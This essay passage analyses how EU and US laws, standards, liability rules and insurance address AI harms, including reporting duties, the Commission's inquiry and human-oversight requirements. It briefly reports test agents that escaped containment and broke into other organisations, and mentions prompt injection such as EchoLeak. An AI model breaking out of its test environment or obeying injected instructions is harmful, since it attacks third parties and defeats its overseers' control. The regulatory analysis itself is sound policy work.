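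According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how hard it is to spread a solution depends on whether one party can impose it centrally and how readily people will adopt it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. AI products also differ in how easily a fix can be spread. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak centrally, but thousands of OpenClaw owners each have to install an update or correct a setting.

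They expected digital systems to be easier to patch than physical and social ones. That expectation fits the software around an AI model better than the model itself. They also accepted that many kinds of misuse have some workable defence, whether technical, institutional or behavioural.

To guard against the cloned voice, a company can require staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money. Staff may still trust the voice, but that trust is no longer enough to authorise a payment. The rule works only if employees follow it even when the supposed chief executive sounds impatient. A bank could protect many more people by delaying unusually large payments to new recipients, though this would also hold up some legitimate ones. Although neither the company nor the bank created the weakness, the bank may be able to stop the loss at the lowest cost.

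## Laws, standards and incentives that address each origin

The party that could prevent a harm most cheaply may do nothing until a law, a contract or an insurer gives it a reason to act. The EU and several US states have passed AI laws that create such reasons, but many of the most detailed duties do not apply yet.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its longest list of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or keep a medical device safe. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

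Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider therefore has a reason to sell its system early and avoid large redesigns, including ones that would make it safer.

### Security duties for AI products

Article 15 of the AI Act is the EU's most direct response to technological vulnerabilities. It requires providers of high-risk systems to give them an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. It names data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidential data as threats to address. But it sets no minimum, such as the share of attacks a system must withstand. Since developers can only partly repair many of these weaknesses, the meaning of "appropriate" will depend on standards and court decisions. The article does not apply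 until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows yet whether it works.

The amended AI Act treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on software and connected devices. This does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, so a secure system that produces false information could still breach the article.

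Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report a month later. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty also covers products the manufacturer no longer supports, and a customer complaint or a news story can trigger the deadlines.

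The duty fits attacks on software much better than other failures of AI. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, limits the first category to vulnerabilities that a "malicious actor" is exploiting. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, would probably not have qualified, because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. When a chatbot gives a false legal citation, no malicious actor is involved. Many chatbots are also purely online services that people use without installing anything, and the law generally does not treat such services as products.

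It is too early to know whether the reporting duty makes products safer. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that the platform is running, but awareness of the law may be low. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and benefits from alarm about the deadline, but the survey came from two open-source organisations.

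### General-purpose models and the Commission's inquiry

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft or tampering. These duties apply to the model's provider, so a law firm or hospital that uses the model carelessly does not breach them.

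The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first inquiry concerns agents that left their test environments. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing attacked three other organisations. The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office then sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

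By 6 December the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that both incidents happened during such tests. Stanciuc also describes the opposite view that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption should be harder to use for a model already on sale than for one the company never planned to release. If the Commission loses this argument, its rules may not cover the period when developers switch off filters to measure a model's full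 abilities.

The July amendments also gave the AI Office direct supervision of many AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. The Office can order access to these systems and require companies to keep their data and documents. A company that ignores these orders may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers help because outside investigators rarely see internal records. However, national authorities still supervise most companies that build products on someone else's model.

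Those companies often can't inspect the model they depend on. Under the amended Article 25, if a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The article also won't apply until at least December 2027.

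### Voluntary standards and public catalogues

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that organisations can use now. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it lists who is mainly responsible for each. For example, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers must record where they obtained public training data, so that they can check whether a later report of poisoning concerns data they used. If developers can't fix a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users.

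Besides technical measures, this standard requires security training suited to each employee's role. But it does little about the economic problem, because operators choose their safeguards partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company may tolerate a large risk because other people would bear the loss. The standard is also voluntary, and following it does not by itself prove compliance with Article 15. Nobody appears to have compared incidents at organisations that follow it with incidents at those that don't.

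US standards for AI security are less complete. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the government's catalogue of security measures to AI. NIST plans guidance on assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In October, the latest draft on the project's page was a January outline for predictive models, although agents had caused the summer's most serious known break-ins.

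In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Its index lets people refer to a particular type of attack, which could make reports from different companies easier to compare. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's incident response guidelines and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do.

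Public catalogues of software flaws also rely mainly on voluntary work. The CVE rules allow AI flaws to be listed, but companies can decline to assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks and made-up answers. The Cyber Resilience Act may add some records, because ENISA is to enter reported vulnerabilities in a European database once they are public and a fix exists. It will not add records of weaknesses that nobody has exploited, or of general model tendencies that have no fix.

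### What counts as an incident in law

The legal definition of an incident determines which failures authorities hear about. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions. The AI Act's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. This duty was not itself postponed, but it has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

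California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take an enormous amount of computing power to train. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Such incidents include stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, if someone is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

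New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting one, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied the definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* introduced a much broader term, "SI control incident". It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instructions from anyone and that break its operator's rules or security measures, even if nobody is hurt. If an agent sends out a customer list because an attacker's email told it to, this is not a control incident, because the agent followed an outsider's instruction. The definition therefore separates prompt injection from cases where an agent departs from its task on its own, a distinction that many incident counts do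 not make.

Suppose an agent under test breaks into another company's servers and copies private data, without injuring anyone. The definitions give different results.

| Definition | Would the break-in count? | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "serious incident" | Possibly, if it breaches rules that protect privacy | Yes, for providers that the Act covers |
| SB 53 and RAISE, "critical safety incident" | Probably not, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | Yes, for frontier developers, though New York's duty starts in January |
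| Cyber Resilience Act, "actively exploited vulnerability" | Only if the flaw is in a covered product and an agent can be a "malicious actor" | Yes, for the product's manufacturer |
| US agencies, "control incident" | Yes | No |

The broadest definition is thus the one that creates no duty, although the agencies' practices include telling affected parties, the government and the public. The agencies also advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent, which is highly relevant to OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July.

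The US data-breach laws are the best evidence that reporting duties can work, but they may have worked partly by letting customers protect themselves. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the people affected, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the law's benefit depends more on what officials do with the reports. One advantage of SB 53 over the EU's rules is that the largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models.

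### Who pays for the harm

Liability rules can make the company that could have prevented a loss pay for it. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

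The directive also has rules for harm with several origins. If a criminal exploits a flaw in a product, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update within its control. If the injured person was partly at fault, a court can reduce the payment or refuse it. These rules give manufacturers a reason to fix technological weaknesses, but the parties can still dispute whether a user should have noticed a mistake.

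The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data that people do not use for work. A patient injured by a health app could therefore claim. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as a fine that a law firm pays for a false citation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. No claim under the new rules can have reached judgment yet, so there is no direct evidence of their effect.

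Liability also has less effect on a company that can't pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets that could cause $20 million in damage has only $2 million to lose. In the security-spending model from the economics of breaches, with the same 50% starting risk and effectiveness of spending, it would spend about $0.2 million on security and leave a 35% risk. A company that could pay the full $20 million would spend about $1.7 million and cut the risk to 11%.

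Insurance could solve this if insurers charged careful companies less and paid victims when something went wrong. But some insurers are moving to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional policy.

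Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a flaw in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Excluding AI failures from cover may make a wealthy company more careful, since it has to bear the loss itself, but for a small company it mostly means that victims go unpaid. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, and some assess the system first. That could reward safer products, but there is little public evidence that premiums follow actual risk or that insured systems fail less often.

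Contracts can undo some of these incentives by moving responsibility to the customer. Draft EU guidelines would limit this for high-risk systems. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a general clause that forbids high-risk uses would not be enough if the provider's marketing and examples make those uses foreseeable. The provider would have to exclude them clearly and consistently in all its materials.

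### Protecting employees and outside testers

Employees often know about commercial pressure that never appears in public records. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees, such as an engineer who reports that a deadline left no time to test a legal chatbot, would have to rely on other laws.

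The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They cover more kinds of wrongdoing than SB 53 does, but an employee who reports a risky launch must still have reasonable grounds to believe that it breaks a rule.

Outside testers have weaker protection. In the US, someone who probes an AI system without permission may break computer-crime law or the provider's terms of use. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue testers or close their accounts. The policy also covers a tester who looks for stolen data more clearly than one who looks for discrimination or dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US government declined to add an exemption for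 AI research to the copyright law against bypassing technical locks, partly because other obstacles, such as account bans, mattered more.

Companies could remove much of the risk to people who test AI systems responsibly by promising not to sue or ban them, as Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Signatories of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice make this promise to independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, but the companies decide whom to admit. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy on how people can report vulnerabilities. That would help where vendors have no reporting channel, though a vendor can still exclude harmful answers from the policy, as many bug bounties do.

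### Duties about how people use AI

The AI Act addresses user behaviour through training, human oversight and bans on certain practices. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026, it has only required them to "support the development of AI literacy", and no employee has to reach a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

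The weaker duty may not make much difference to safety. Even doctors who had taken an AI course scored much lower when ChatGPT gave them wrong recommendations. Training can help people who do not know that a chatbot invents sources, but it does little for people who know this and have no time to check. Attendance records show only that staff took a course, so a company has to test them on planted errors to find out whether the course worked.

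Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It covers a system only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that presses a lonely teenager to keep paying might meet these conditions. A case would be harder to prove if every message was kind and the user slowly withdrew from friends.

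Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to generate such content.

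The ban is close to the rule that misuse reveals a vulnerability when a workable safeguard would have prevented the misuse. It places a duty on the provider without excusing the person who makes the image. It should get stricter as safeguards improve, because the European Parliament and Council measure adequacy against the state of the art. The ban is only days old, so its effect is unknown.

Some US states regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every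 three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

These laws fit a sudden crisis better than gradual dependence. The reminder does little for users who already know that the chatbot is a machine and are attached to it anyway. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 30 minutes every evening would never reach the three-hour mark. From July 2027, California's operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will show how often the procedures are used, but only a comparison with similar users could show whether the procedures prevent harm.

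### Instruments and their gaps

| Origin | Instrument | Duty-holder | Status in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No minimum resistance to attack |
| Technological | AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Applies, with fines possible since August | May not cover tests before release |
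| Technological | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | Applies since September | Little use for failures without an attacker |
| Technological | ETSI standard | Developers, operators and those who control data | Voluntary | Operators set their own risk tolerance |
| Technological | US guidance and flaw catalogues | None in general | Voluntary, partly in draft | Little finished guidance on agents |
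| Socioeconomic | Product liability directive | Manufacturers | Covers products marketed after 9 December | No purely financial loss |
| Socioeconomic | SB 53 and RAISE | Frontier developers | California's applies, New York's starts in January | Most everyday harms fall outside |
| Socioeconomic | Insurance exclusions | None, since insurers choose | In use | Victims of small companies may go unpaid |
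| Socioeconomic | Protection for outside testers | Prosecutors and companies, mostly by policy or promise | Partial | Account bans and private lawsuits |
| Behavioural | AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, with related duties for deployers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No test of whether overseers catch errors |
| Behavioural | AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Applies in weaker form since July | No required level of knowledge |
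| Behavioural | AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers | Applies, with new bans since 2 December | Slow harm is hard to prove |
| Behavioural | Companion chatbot laws | Operators | Apply in New York and California | Reminders miss short daily use |

None of these instruments directly regulates the pressure to launch before a competitor. Liability and fines can make a rushed launch more expensive, but only if someone detects the harm and connects it to the product. They deter least when the harm is small for each person or slow to appear, because few victims will sue and regulators may not hear of it.

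### Whether oversight duties protect people or shift blame to them

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's decisions, and stop it. For most systems that identify people by face or other bodily features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A related article will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

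Supporters can point out that these duties fall on companies rather than on the overseer. Without them, an employer could buy a system with no stop button or tell staff never to disagree with it. A human decision-maker can notice circumstances the designers did not foresee, and gives a rejected applicant someone to appeal to. The trial with warning lights also suggests that better design can make oversight more effective.

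Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenges this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make a government more willing to use a flawed algorithm, because there seems to be a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same danger, which can include prosecution, as it did for the operator in Tempe.

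The evidence on attention supports much of this criticism. Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. If two such people checked each command independently, both would still approve about three-quarters of the dangerous ones. Reviewers of a face match may be more careful than paid software testers. But two colleagues who see the same high-confidence result may also make the same mistake, which would reduce the benefit of the second check.

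Green proposes that before an institution uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that decision and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. An employer could test this oversight, for example, by planting known errors and counting how many the staff catch. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no such test. ETSI comes somewhat closer, because it requires developers or operators who rely on oversight as a safeguard to verify the technical measures that support it.

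Who should answer for a missed error also depends partly on the overseer's working conditions. Suppose a hospital has one employee check 400 AI-generated summaries a day, and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. If the hospital allows one hour for work that takes about two hours and 13 minutes, the employee can read only 180, and the other 220 go unchecked however conscientious the employee is. The hospital created that weakness and can remove it by allowing more time or sending fewer summaries for review. If the employee has enough time, clear information and the authority to reject a summary, it is much fairer to hold the employee responsible for approving one unread.
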